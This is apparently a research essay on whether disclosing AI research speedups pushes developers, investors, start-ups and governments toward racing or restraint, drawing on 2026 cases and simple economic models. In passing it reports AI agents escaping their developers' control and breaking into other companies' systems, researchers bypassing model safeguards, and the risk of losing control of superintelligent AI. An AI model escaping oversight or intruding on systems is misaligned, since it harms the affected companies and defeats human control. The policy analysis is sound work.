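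Most of this looks like reallocation, since OpenAI would not have had to delay other projects if it had had idle engineers and spare chips. Moving effort from agents and advertising to ChatGPT makes ChatGPT improve faster without increasing the total effort. The change might even help AI safety a little, because autonomous agents are closer to automated research than a better chatbot is. The surge may have added some effort through longer hours, though probably for weeks rather than years.

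OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said later that month that the company had declared a code red several times before. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), he describes a code red as a way to focus everyone on a single goal while they drop lower-priority tasks. A company that repeatedly needs to do this is not usually working at full speed on any one project, even if it is always busy. If a research speedup at a rival led OpenAI to declare a code red about automated research, its effort there could rise even if its total effort didn't. The maximum-effort objection is about total effort, so it can miss this kind of shift.

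Both code reds were also reactions to products. Users can leave ChatGPT for Gemini on the day Gemini improves, and OpenAI can see the loss in its figures within weeks. When a rival announces faster research, no customers leave until the research leads to something they can use. Executives may therefore react less urgently to news of a research speedup than they did to ChatGPT or Gemini 3.

### Reactions to news about research

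Ding cites a case that seems more relevant to the dispute, in which OpenAI began a mathematics effort within days of a rumor. The public evidence that the rumor prompted the effort is thin. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, but Axios' account of that week does not mention a rumor.

If the account is right, OpenAI responded within a few days, which is too little time to build a data center or recruit a team, so it must have used researchers and chips it already had. That makes the response another case of reallocation, unless some of them had been idle. The effort went into mathematics, where success shows how capable a model is but does not directly speed up AI research. Because a rumor triggered the response, official silence would not have prevented it.

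On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" and published its figures on agents. The following weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down. He wrote that capabilities had been advancing so quickly since about the summer that work on the risks needed time to keep up. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favorably.

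Amodei had been thinking about the problem for months, so OpenAI's disclosure does not deserve the credit for this. Anthropic's behavior was also less restrained than the essay. Its compute bill rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. Most of the third quarter came before the essay, and much of the spending followed from earlier contracts, but about half was short-term compute that the company had chosen to buy at a high price.

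In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a more direct measure of the company's progress, a chart of its pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Pachocki admitted that the chart "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged the need for shared safety measures to be more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve.

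So the visible response to this disclosure was another disclosure. A few weeks is much too short to tell whether Anthropic also brought forward a training run, which it would have had no reason to announce. The exchange is better evidence of what the developers believe. OpenAI saw helping its competitors in this way as a drawback, but not a serious enough one to keep the chart secret.

### What the developers say about slowing down

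Several senior people at the leading developers say they would like to go more slowly if everyone did. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter from July, include Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki and Chen from OpenAI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Another signatory, the Google scientist Stephanie Chan, said that many AI leaders, including DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported being able to slow down.

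In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is about as close as a leading developer has come to saying that it races at maximum effort, although he may have meant "maximum speed" loosely. He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but thought that the situation required broader interventions.

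When Anthropic published figures on how it uses AI and divides its compute, it said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. By November it could also point to some voluntary steps, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes alongside proposed principles for legislation.

There are reasons to discount all of this. Karpf notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one, so a general slowdown might have suited it. Bores complained that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company also risks little by promising to slow down if everyone else does when nobody expects everyone else to agree. Still, a company that wanted maximum speed for its own sake would have little reason to make the letter's request for government help in slowing down.

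If the developers mean what they say, they want to go as fast as possible only while their rivals are fast. That doesn't show that they could go faster. Suppose a developer has the resources for 100 units of effort, and that what it wants to put in is

60 + 0.6 × (its rival's effort).

When the rival puts in 100 units of effort, the developer wants to put in 120 but can manage only 100. If it hears that the rival has doubled its effort to 200, it wants to put in 180 but still manages only 100. The developer would slow down only if the rival dropped below 67, because only then would it want to put in less than 100. It can sincerely want a slower race and yet never change its pace, because it hears only about small changes in the rival's effort.

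Once the developer has begun to hold back, it can respond to a rival that speeds up. Suppose an accident frightens its staff, and they now want to put in 30 units less effort than before, whatever the rival's pace. With the rival at 100, the developer puts in 90. If the rival then speeds up to 110, the developer goes up to 96. Before the accident, the same change in the rival's pace would have had no effect. The maximum-effort objection will therefore probably weaken if the leading developers start to slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its work.

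## Whether disclosure draws in investors and second-tier firms

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, less than two weeks after METR published its estimate of the company's research speedup. Critics of the maximum-effort objection expect such news to attract money. Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of about $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion from private share sales to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

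### What Anthropic's investors paid for

Anthropic's IPO does not clearly show that METR's findings excited investors, because whether they were more or less eager than expected depends on which expectation one uses. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reports that Anthropic enlarged the sale by about 19% and set the price above its target range, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) compares that valuation with an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

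Other funding came too early for disclosure to explain it. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion on May 28, and filed confidentially for the share offering on June 1. On June 4, it published *When AI builds itself*, which reports how much of its code Claude writes. Epoch AI notes that lenders had arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's data centers and chips in early 2026, before its revenue jumped.

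Revenue explains the company's value fairly well. It was running at about $47 billion a year in May. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that it was roughly $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. Dividing the valuation by annual revenue gives

May: 965 / 47 ≈ 21

November: 1,500 / 68 ≈ 22.

Investors paid about the same for each dollar of revenue before and after Anthropic's disclosures. The November figure is probably a little too high, since revenue had most likely grown again by then.

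This doesn't quite settle the matter, because investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue when growth slows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third. Together with the first-half total, this implies growth of about 150% from the first quarter to the second. News about automated research may therefore have held up the price per dollar of revenue, but so may the company's newer models or the premium investors pay for shares they can sell on any day.

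Mowshowitz also reports that prediction markets on Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when the third-quarter revenue came out, a rare measurement of how investors reacted to a single piece of news. Mowshowitz thinks they would have fallen further if people hadn't already known that the company was having a rough patch. Investors' reaction to METR's estimate can't be measured from Anthropic's share price, because the shares began trading two weeks later. Future disclosures should be easier to study, because a researcher could compare Anthropic's share price with those of similar companies on the day of an announcement, as long as no other important news came out that day.

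The prospectus makes the two explanations especially hard to separate. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anyone who bought shares after reading this was paying for both the revenue and the plan. Many buyers probably knew the plan already. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Wall Street knew both Anthropic's and OpenAI's stories "very well" by June.

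Whatever attracted the money, nearly all of it went to the company that had made the disclosures, not to the rivals the critics worry about. OpenAI was lowering its expectations at the time, and EconoTimes puts its latest target valuation at $1.25 trillion. In June, analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* had argued that investors might not want to fund two such large offerings at once. If they were right, a disclosure that impresses investors could slow a rival by drawing away money it would otherwise have raised. The disclosure would also speed up the company that made it, and counting only rivals' reactions misses that effect.

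That extra speed would probably come later. Mowshowitz reports that before the offering Anthropic already had about $131 billion on hand and had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. The new money makes those commitments easier to keep but doesn't deliver chips any sooner. The new shareholders also can't easily demand more speed, because the seven cofounders keep 50.1% of the vote on shareholder matters.

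### Start-ups that aim at self-improving AI

Investors could also respond by funding new competitors. Four start-ups that work on AI that improves itself, or improves other AI, announced large funding rounds in 2026:

| Start-up | Announced | Amount raised | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | May 13 | $650 million | AI that rewrites and improves its own code |
| Mirendil | June 24 | $200 million | A platform on which other organizations can automate AI research |
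| Noeri | November 16 | $110 million | Systems for businesses that improve over time |
| Discovery Loop | December 2 | $1.2 billion | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering |

Recursive was four months old when it announced its funding round, with fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). The Decoder notes that the Financial Times had reported a round of more than $500 million in April, so the investors cannot have been reacting to Anthropic's June figures. GV, a venture capital fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of the lead investors. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* praises the founders' records and sums up the idea behind the company as "AI is code, and now AI can code". Anyone who had used a coding agent could have learned that AI can code.

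Mirendil fits the critics' account better, at least in its timing. It announced its funding 20 days after Anthropic's disclosure, and Hamid (2026) wrote in *Mirendil* that the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins had invested partly because there were now "real signs of models doing meaningful AI research".

But Mirendil's investors could learn more from its founders than from a blog post. Dina (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that the founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025. Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026), two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, write in *Investing in Mirendil* that Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's platform for automated research, at first alone. Investors who can question the person who built the system probably learn little from a published figure about its effects.

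They were also attracted by what the leading developers refuse to share. Bornstein and Aubakirova point out that most large AI companies have such a platform but little reason to release it to competitors, and that Anthropic's model Fable 5 blocked advanced AI research along with bioweapons and cyberattacks. Dina adds that the companies' terms of service stop outsiders from using their models to automate AI research. Mirendil plans to sell what these companies withhold. Secrecy can therefore also bring in newcomers by leaving a gap in the market. Mirendil could have an outsized effect because each of its customers would get better tools for building AI.

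Noeri announced its round 11 days after METR's assessment (Wheatley, 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*), which is a short time to arrange $110 million from scratch. Discovery Loop had more time to respond to Anthropic's disclosures. Jeff Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, and three others founded it in August. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) describes their aims and doesn't mention any rival's research speedup, but this is weak evidence that the disclosures didn't prompt them, since few founders would advertise that a competitor had given them the idea.

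Dean also discloses a speedup of his own. He writes that the 43 people at Discovery Loop are, by "various metrics", at least ten times as productive per person as what they have seen elsewhere, and that their agents have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. He also invites readers to apply for jobs. Start-ups that need money and staff have a strong incentive to publish claims like these. If the leading developers said nothing, investors would still hear about large speedups, but from people with a stronger motive to promote their companies.

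The four companies raised about $2.2 billion between them. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, this would last about 20 days. So even if disclosure had caused all four rounds, it would have added little to the effort going into frontier AI. But it would also have added companies, and a small research group sometimes finds an idea that larger ones have missed.

### Firms that fell behind

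Meta's response to the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how a rich company may react when it falls behind. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. DeepSeek had built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, so each company was learning from the other.

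That April, Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also offered very large pay packages to researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to R1, to Llama 4, or to its rivals' steady progress. But all of it happened a year before Anthropic published its June figures. Meta could see how far behind it was by comparing released models, and didn't need to know how quickly anyone's research was going.

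Meta's example supports the critics in one respect, because the company had slack and bad news led it to use some. It could also fund the effort from its advertising profits, without having to persuade investors. But much of that slack was gone by 2026, and a published research speedup would have reached a company that was already trying very hard to catch up. Meta's 2026 models still trailed the leading developers' models. Evidently, a second-tier developer can increase its effort a great deal without reaching the frontier, at least within a year or so.

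Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, also raised its effort. Bornstein and Aubakirova describe how it first relied on other companies' models, then built its own on top of open ones, and then moved to training frontier models from scratch at SpaceX. They say the product performed better and made more economic sense at each stage. If so, Cursor would have had a business reason to move toward the frontier even if no rival had announced anything.

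Character.AI, by contrast, a chatbot start-up that once trained its own large models, turned to models built by others after Google licensed its technology and hired both of its founders in August 2024. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, blamed the cost of training at the frontier. This is roughly what the theory of discouraged laggards predicts for a firm that can't afford to keep competing for a small chance of winning.

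Money seems to explain the difference between these firms better than news does. Meta had its own, Cursor could train at SpaceX, and Character.AI would have had to keep raising more. A large speedup at a leading developer might therefore spur a company like Meta to try to catch up and lead one like Character.AI to give up sooner. Three cases can't show which reaction is more common, especially since a company that spends billions on catching up gets far more attention than one that starts using someone else's model.

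### How knowledge reaches followers

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge is "leaky", so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Most of the ways knowledge leaks don't depend on anyone publishing a research speedup.

Distilling a model requires access to its outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had run campaigns to copy its models' abilities. The companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to collect outputs to train on. The accounts would have worked just as well if Anthropic had kept its speedup figures secret. At most, such figures might help a follower decide whose models to copy, which it can already do by trying them. Publishing an unreleased model's test scores would not let anyone distill it either, though giving outsiders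 access to it might.

Competitors also learn methods from published research. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most language models today, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers, as Mirendil's founders presumably did.

Arbel and Tokson's most important example is harder for defenders of disclosure to answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Researchers had long suspected that models would do better if they used more computing power while answering, but nobody outside the company knew how well this would work on a large scale. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked and shifted their efforts toward it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and seeing o1's results may have been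 enough to speed up its work.

DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning models before it saw o1, in which case the release helped it less than the dates suggest. DeepSeek could also test o1 for itself, which it could not have done if OpenAI had only published a number. But the example shows why it matters which result a company discloses. Announcing that an unreleased model can do something entirely new is quite like releasing o1. If OpenAI had announced what o1 could do three months before releasing it, followers would have known three months earlier that the approach was worth pursuing.

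A research speedup is less like o1. By late 2026 all three leading developers were openly using AI in their research, and investors had put $2.2 billion into start-ups that assume this use of AI can go much further. A follower might still learn from METR's estimate how large the gain was, but would hardly be surprised that there was one.

If information leaks as quickly as Arbel and Tokson believe, investors have some reason to fund followers, who can copy much of what a leader has paid to discover. But quick leaks also make secrecy less valuable, because rivals will soon learn whatever a company hides. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even recursive self-improvement would create a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, and think rivals would catch up soon after their own systems started to improve themselves. An investor who agrees would see a large speedup as a temporary advantage and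 have less reason to fear missing the last chance to invest.

They acknowledge that some technology does not leak. A few countries and companies have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because both depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. A new AI developer can copy an algorithm, but it still has to buy chips made with those machines.

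### New competitors for the same chips

If chips are scarce, a newcomer mostly gets them at someone else's expense. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose there are 100 units of chips for frontier AI, all of them in use. Leading developers hold 80 units and second-tier developers hold 20. An impressive disclosure persuades investors to fund a newcomer, which buys 10 units by offering a higher price. If the existing users each give up a tenth of their chips, the leaders now have 72 units and the second-tier developers have 18:

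72 + 18 + 10 = 100.

The newcomer adds a competitor but no computing power, so total effort, measured in chips, hasn't changed. Economists call this crowding out. Total effort rises only once the chip supply grows. The higher price gives chipmakers a reason to expand. If they eventually make 10 extra units because of it, the old developers can replace the 10 they gave up and hold 100 between them again, while the newcomer keeps its 10, bringing the total to 110.

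Recursive is a small example of a newcomer using computing capacity that other developers want. Amazon announced that the start-up would spend $410 million over several years on its cloud service. Amazon also supplies Anthropic, but that would cover less than four days of Anthropic's compute spending, so the deal will barely affect Anthropic's supply.

Crowding out is incomplete if the newcomer outbids companies that weren't racing. Many companies use AI chips for ordinary work such as recommending videos. If the newcomer in the example gets half of its 10 units from these companies, which aren't part of the original 100, frontier effort immediately rises to 105.

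It also matters whether chips or money are scarcer. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. The Information, introducing a panel on financing, said instead that capital was becoming the main bottleneck, since a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The panelists came from three companies that rent out computing power and need investors themselves, so they are not neutral. But if capital is the bottleneck, new money pays for data centers that would otherwise go unbuilt, and total effort rises as soon as they open. Developers would then also compete for investors, and a newcomer could take funding that would have gone to a rival.

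In either case, more money increases the supply of chips over several years. Epoch AI describes the $34.5 billion chip deal for Anthropic as the start of a platform through which Broadcom and two investment firms hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing power by 2028. The chips in that deal need just over one gigawatt. If investors stay enthusiastic, new competitors will eventually get chips without reducing anyone else's supply.

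The critics' reply is therefore weaker over the next year than over the next five. Someone who expects AI to surpass human researchers within a year or two should care mostly about the period when chips are still scarce, but the shortage should not reassure someone who expects this in the 2030s.

Newcomers can do harm even during a shortage, because they make it harder to agree on restraint. Suppose a slowdown needs every developer's consent, and each has an independent 90% chance of giving it. The chance that all of them agree is about 73% with three developers (0.9³) and 53% with six (0.9⁶). Real decisions aren't independent, since one company's consent makes the next company's more likely, and the leading developers might reasonably slow down without a start-up that has few chips. But start-ups may also be less willing to agree than the leaders. Google could pause automated AI research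 and still have its search business, whereas Recursive would be giving up the work that investors gave it $650 million to do.

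## Whether disclosure moves governments to race or to restrain

A start-up needs investors before it can compete at the frontier, but a large government can pay for AI out of taxes and order companies to share their data centers. Most governments have so far used little of this capacity to build frontier AI. If news of faster research persuaded one of them to try, that government could add more effort than all the new start-ups combined. Unlike start-ups, governments can also make other developers slow down.

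### The Mythos announcement

The clearest case so far is the disclosure about Claude Mythos Preview, the unreleased model in Ding's opening example. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

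Anthropic published these results but withheld most of what an attacker could use. It gave technical details only for some flaws that developers had already patched. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash that would let it prove later that it had known the details. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

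Anthropic used the announcement to warn but also to call for competition, writing that the new capabilities were another reason for the US and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". It had already been discussing the model with US officials, so at least some of them knew about it before the announcement.

A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer requests from security professionals. OpenAI offered it to a limited group of vetted users and opened its wider program for defenders to thousands of people. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this a "direct response" to Anthropic. But OpenAI doesn't mention Mythos, and it had started the program in February. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the launch's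 timing more than its content.

In Ding's economic model, the worrying response is for a rival to bring forward a training run, and there is no public sign that OpenAI did so. Its launch was mostly defensive. But a more permissive model is also more useful to any attacker who gets through the vetting, so if OpenAI launched it sooner because of Anthropic, competition may have led it to accept a little more risk.

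### What Washington did by the end of June

The US government at first sought wider access to Mythos for itself, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported on April 17. But it objected when Anthropic wanted to give access to about 70 more companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives compute and security as the reasons. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the AI adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The National Security Agency (NSA) already had access, and officials may not have wanted it to compete with 70 new users.

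In May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary reviews of new models could turn into licensing, slow American developers and hand their lead to China. Trump told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favored the order, and more than 60 of Trump's political allies had just asked for mandatory testing.

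The revised order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers volunteer to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Most of the rest of the order concerns defense, such as protecting government computers and coordinating the repair of vulnerabilities. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

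Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI released its new models to a small group first, at the government's request. The Al Habtoor Research Centre adds that the commerce secretary had called the company personally. The controls on Anthropic ended on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

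| Response | Kind | Connection with the April announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber model and wider program | Mostly defense | Came a week later, but the program already existed |
| White House objection to 70 more users | Restraint on access | Direct, since it concerned Mythos itself |
| Executive order | Defense, with voluntary early access | Probably strong, though the order doesn't name Mythos |
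| Export controls on Anthropic | Restraint on access | Indirect, since they followed a report that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards |
| OpenAI's staged release | Restraint on release | Indirect, since it followed the order and the controls |

These restraints limited who could use the models but didn't stop the developers from training better ones. The controls may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because they covered its foreign employees for two weeks. But delaying a release can widen the gap between the models a company has and the models the public knows about.

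It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the announcement. Axios credits Mythos with "jolting" the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper, but Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order fits Trump's usual preference for broad executive discretion. The order would also have extended an existing arrangement, since the Commerce Department had already signed agreements with leading developers to test models before release. Mythos therefore probably explains the order's timing and focus on hacking better than it explains the voluntary approach. If Anthropic had told only the government about the model, officials might have done much the same.

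A government that restrains its own AI developers can help their foreign competitors. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office in August, argued that the US government could not be passive about dangerous capabilities, but that its unpredictable limits on American models gave customers a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. A Chinese developer that gained customers this way would have more revenue to spend on its next model.

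### Reactions to news about automated research

News about research speedups has had a less visible effect than Mythos. On June 5, the day after Anthropic published its figures on how much code Claude writes, Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks wanted federal testing to consider AI that could improve itself. Anthropic's figures may have prompted this, but Banks was also commenting on an executive order Trump had signed three days earlier.

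The connection is clearer for the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in August. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by the representative's office, calls the bill a direct response to the Pacing the Frontier letter. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing center, would track how well AI can do AI research and could request developers' internal figures, including estimates of how much work goes ahead without human review. In this case, developers' warnings led to a proposal for more disclosure, this time to the government.

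Policy experts used the companies' figures too. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the IFP report from August, cites a project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Of the report's 23 recommendations, two concern transparency about automated research, six concern technology for verifying agreements, and seven come under the heading of extending the US lead.

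Only the last two of those seven, on electricity and data centers, would directly help American developers grow. Four would restrict or track other countries' access to things like chips, chipmaking equipment and the outputs of American models, and one would protect model weights from theft.

Recommending both transparency and a longer lead is consistent, because a country that is further ahead has more time to slow down if it finds a problem. Fist and colleagues propose to identify dangerous kinds of automated research and, once these cross a threshold, give companies incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or new applications. They also recommend talks with China. But the same report makes seven recommendations for keeping the US ahead, and officials in Beijing who read them might reasonably decide to build their own chips faster.

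The strongest proposal for restraint came in September from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

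Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The article argues that this would outlaw models already in use. If so, a company that published a large research speedup would come close to confessing to a crime, and the law would need another way to make companies report honestly.

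The first announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Senator Sanders's office, describes AI agents that escaped their developers' control and broke into other companies' systems. It gives no speedup figures, and a voter can understand a break-in more easily than a twofold speedup. The case for the House monitoring bill and the senators' letter on access to models also cite accidents like these break-ins.

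Representative Casar's later proposal followed a speedup figure more closely. On November 6, a day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone might win some Republican support. But his concern predates METR's estimate. In August, his office had asked in its *Oversight letter to Anthropic* whether the company would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had better safeguards.

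Representative Casar has also used one company's caution to put pressure on another. In the *Anthropic follow up letter*, his office notes that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and asks whether Anthropic would do something comparable. Although a rival might have treated OpenAI's delay as a chance to get ahead, a legislator who hears about it can use it as a standard for other companies.

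### Public money

Little of the American response involved new money for building AI. In his June order, Trump asked officials to check whether existing grant programs had funds for AI that detects vulnerabilities. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute every 19 hours in the third quarter. Both proposals are for defense or oversight.

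Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that senior officials had discussed a larger commitment, taking government stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had floated the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily. If the government bought new shares, the companies would have more to spend on chips, but if the companies gave it existing shares, it might gain influence without adding to their budgets.

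Some officials wanted a race before any of these disclosures. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it aimed to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centers. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers. If Europe was reacting to its rivals, it was reacting to their spending and products, which governments can see whether or not a company publishes its research speedup.

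### What spies know and what leaders act on

If foreign governments already know what is happening inside AI companies, a disclosure shouldn't make them race. Some American politicians think China is trying to find out. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from the senator's office, describes a letter to nine AI companies about state-backed programs, corporate infiltration and coercion. The letter is evidence that China wants American AI technology, but it doesn't establish how much China gets.

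The size of a developer's research speedup may also be harder to steal than a model, because a spy can't copy an estimate that nobody has made. Even with inside access, METR could give only a very uncertain estimate of Anthropic's speedup. Spies can copy algorithms from a computer, however, and may prefer to steal those.

Kokotajlo's argument that China would find out anyway rests on the Manhattan Project, and the history supports much of what he says. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, about six weeks before the first test. When President Truman told Stalin in July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise. The Army had hidden the project's cost in larger budgets and told only a few congressional leaders, so most members of Congress knew nothing about it until the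 Hiroshima bombing in August.

But Stalin's knowledge led only to a fairly small atomic program during the war. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a crash program to build the bomb. Soviet spies had known the important facts for years, but the effort increased greatly only after everyone could see that the weapon worked.

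The war explains some of the delay, since the Soviet Union could not spare much for a distant project while it was fighting Germany. A government also learns far more from the destruction of a city than from a published number. Still, the history weakens the claim that disclosure is harmless if spies already have the information. An intelligence chief may distrust a report or fail to persuade anyone who controls funding, whereas a public event can convince the leader and make it embarrassing to do nothing.

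The American reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 is a more recent example, and it did not require espionage. DeepSeek had published a technical report on its V3 model in late December that put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million. It released R1 on January 20. A week later, alarmed investors sold Nvidia shares, and the company lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry only after that. Specialists, and perhaps some intelligence analysts, had been reading the report for a month, but their knowledge had not produced a comparable public reaction.

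Both cases suggest that espionage is not a complete answer to the critics. China's government might know roughly how fast Anthropic's research is going and still respond to a front-page story about it. The cases also help explain why disclosure could matter in the United States. Officials had talked to Anthropic about Mythos before April 7, but members of Congress outside those talks could not ask questions about it.

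### What a government must believe before it races

Knowing about a speedup does not by itself give a government a reason to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) makes sense only if the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and if governments are rational and understand this.

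The military advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because if progress were gradual, other countries could build their own systems and keep up. The new AI would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all by stopping a nuclear power from retaliating. METR's estimate for Anthropic is weak evidence for either condition, but a government might still read it as the start of a much larger acceleration.

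Katzke and Futerman argue that the same beliefs make racing extremely dangerous. AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the country that built it if people lost control of it, and control is hardest when capabilities jump quickly. A rival that expected to lose might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. Disclosure could therefore lead to war even if it didn't make anyone build AI faster. They think secrecy offers little protection because a project of this size would be almost impossible to hide.

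They call the situation a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each country likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a country, racing alone is worth 3, racing against a rival is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If the country thinks there is a chance p that its rival will hold back, it should do the same when

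4p > 3p + 1 × (1 − p),

that is, when p is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 5, the country would race whatever p was.

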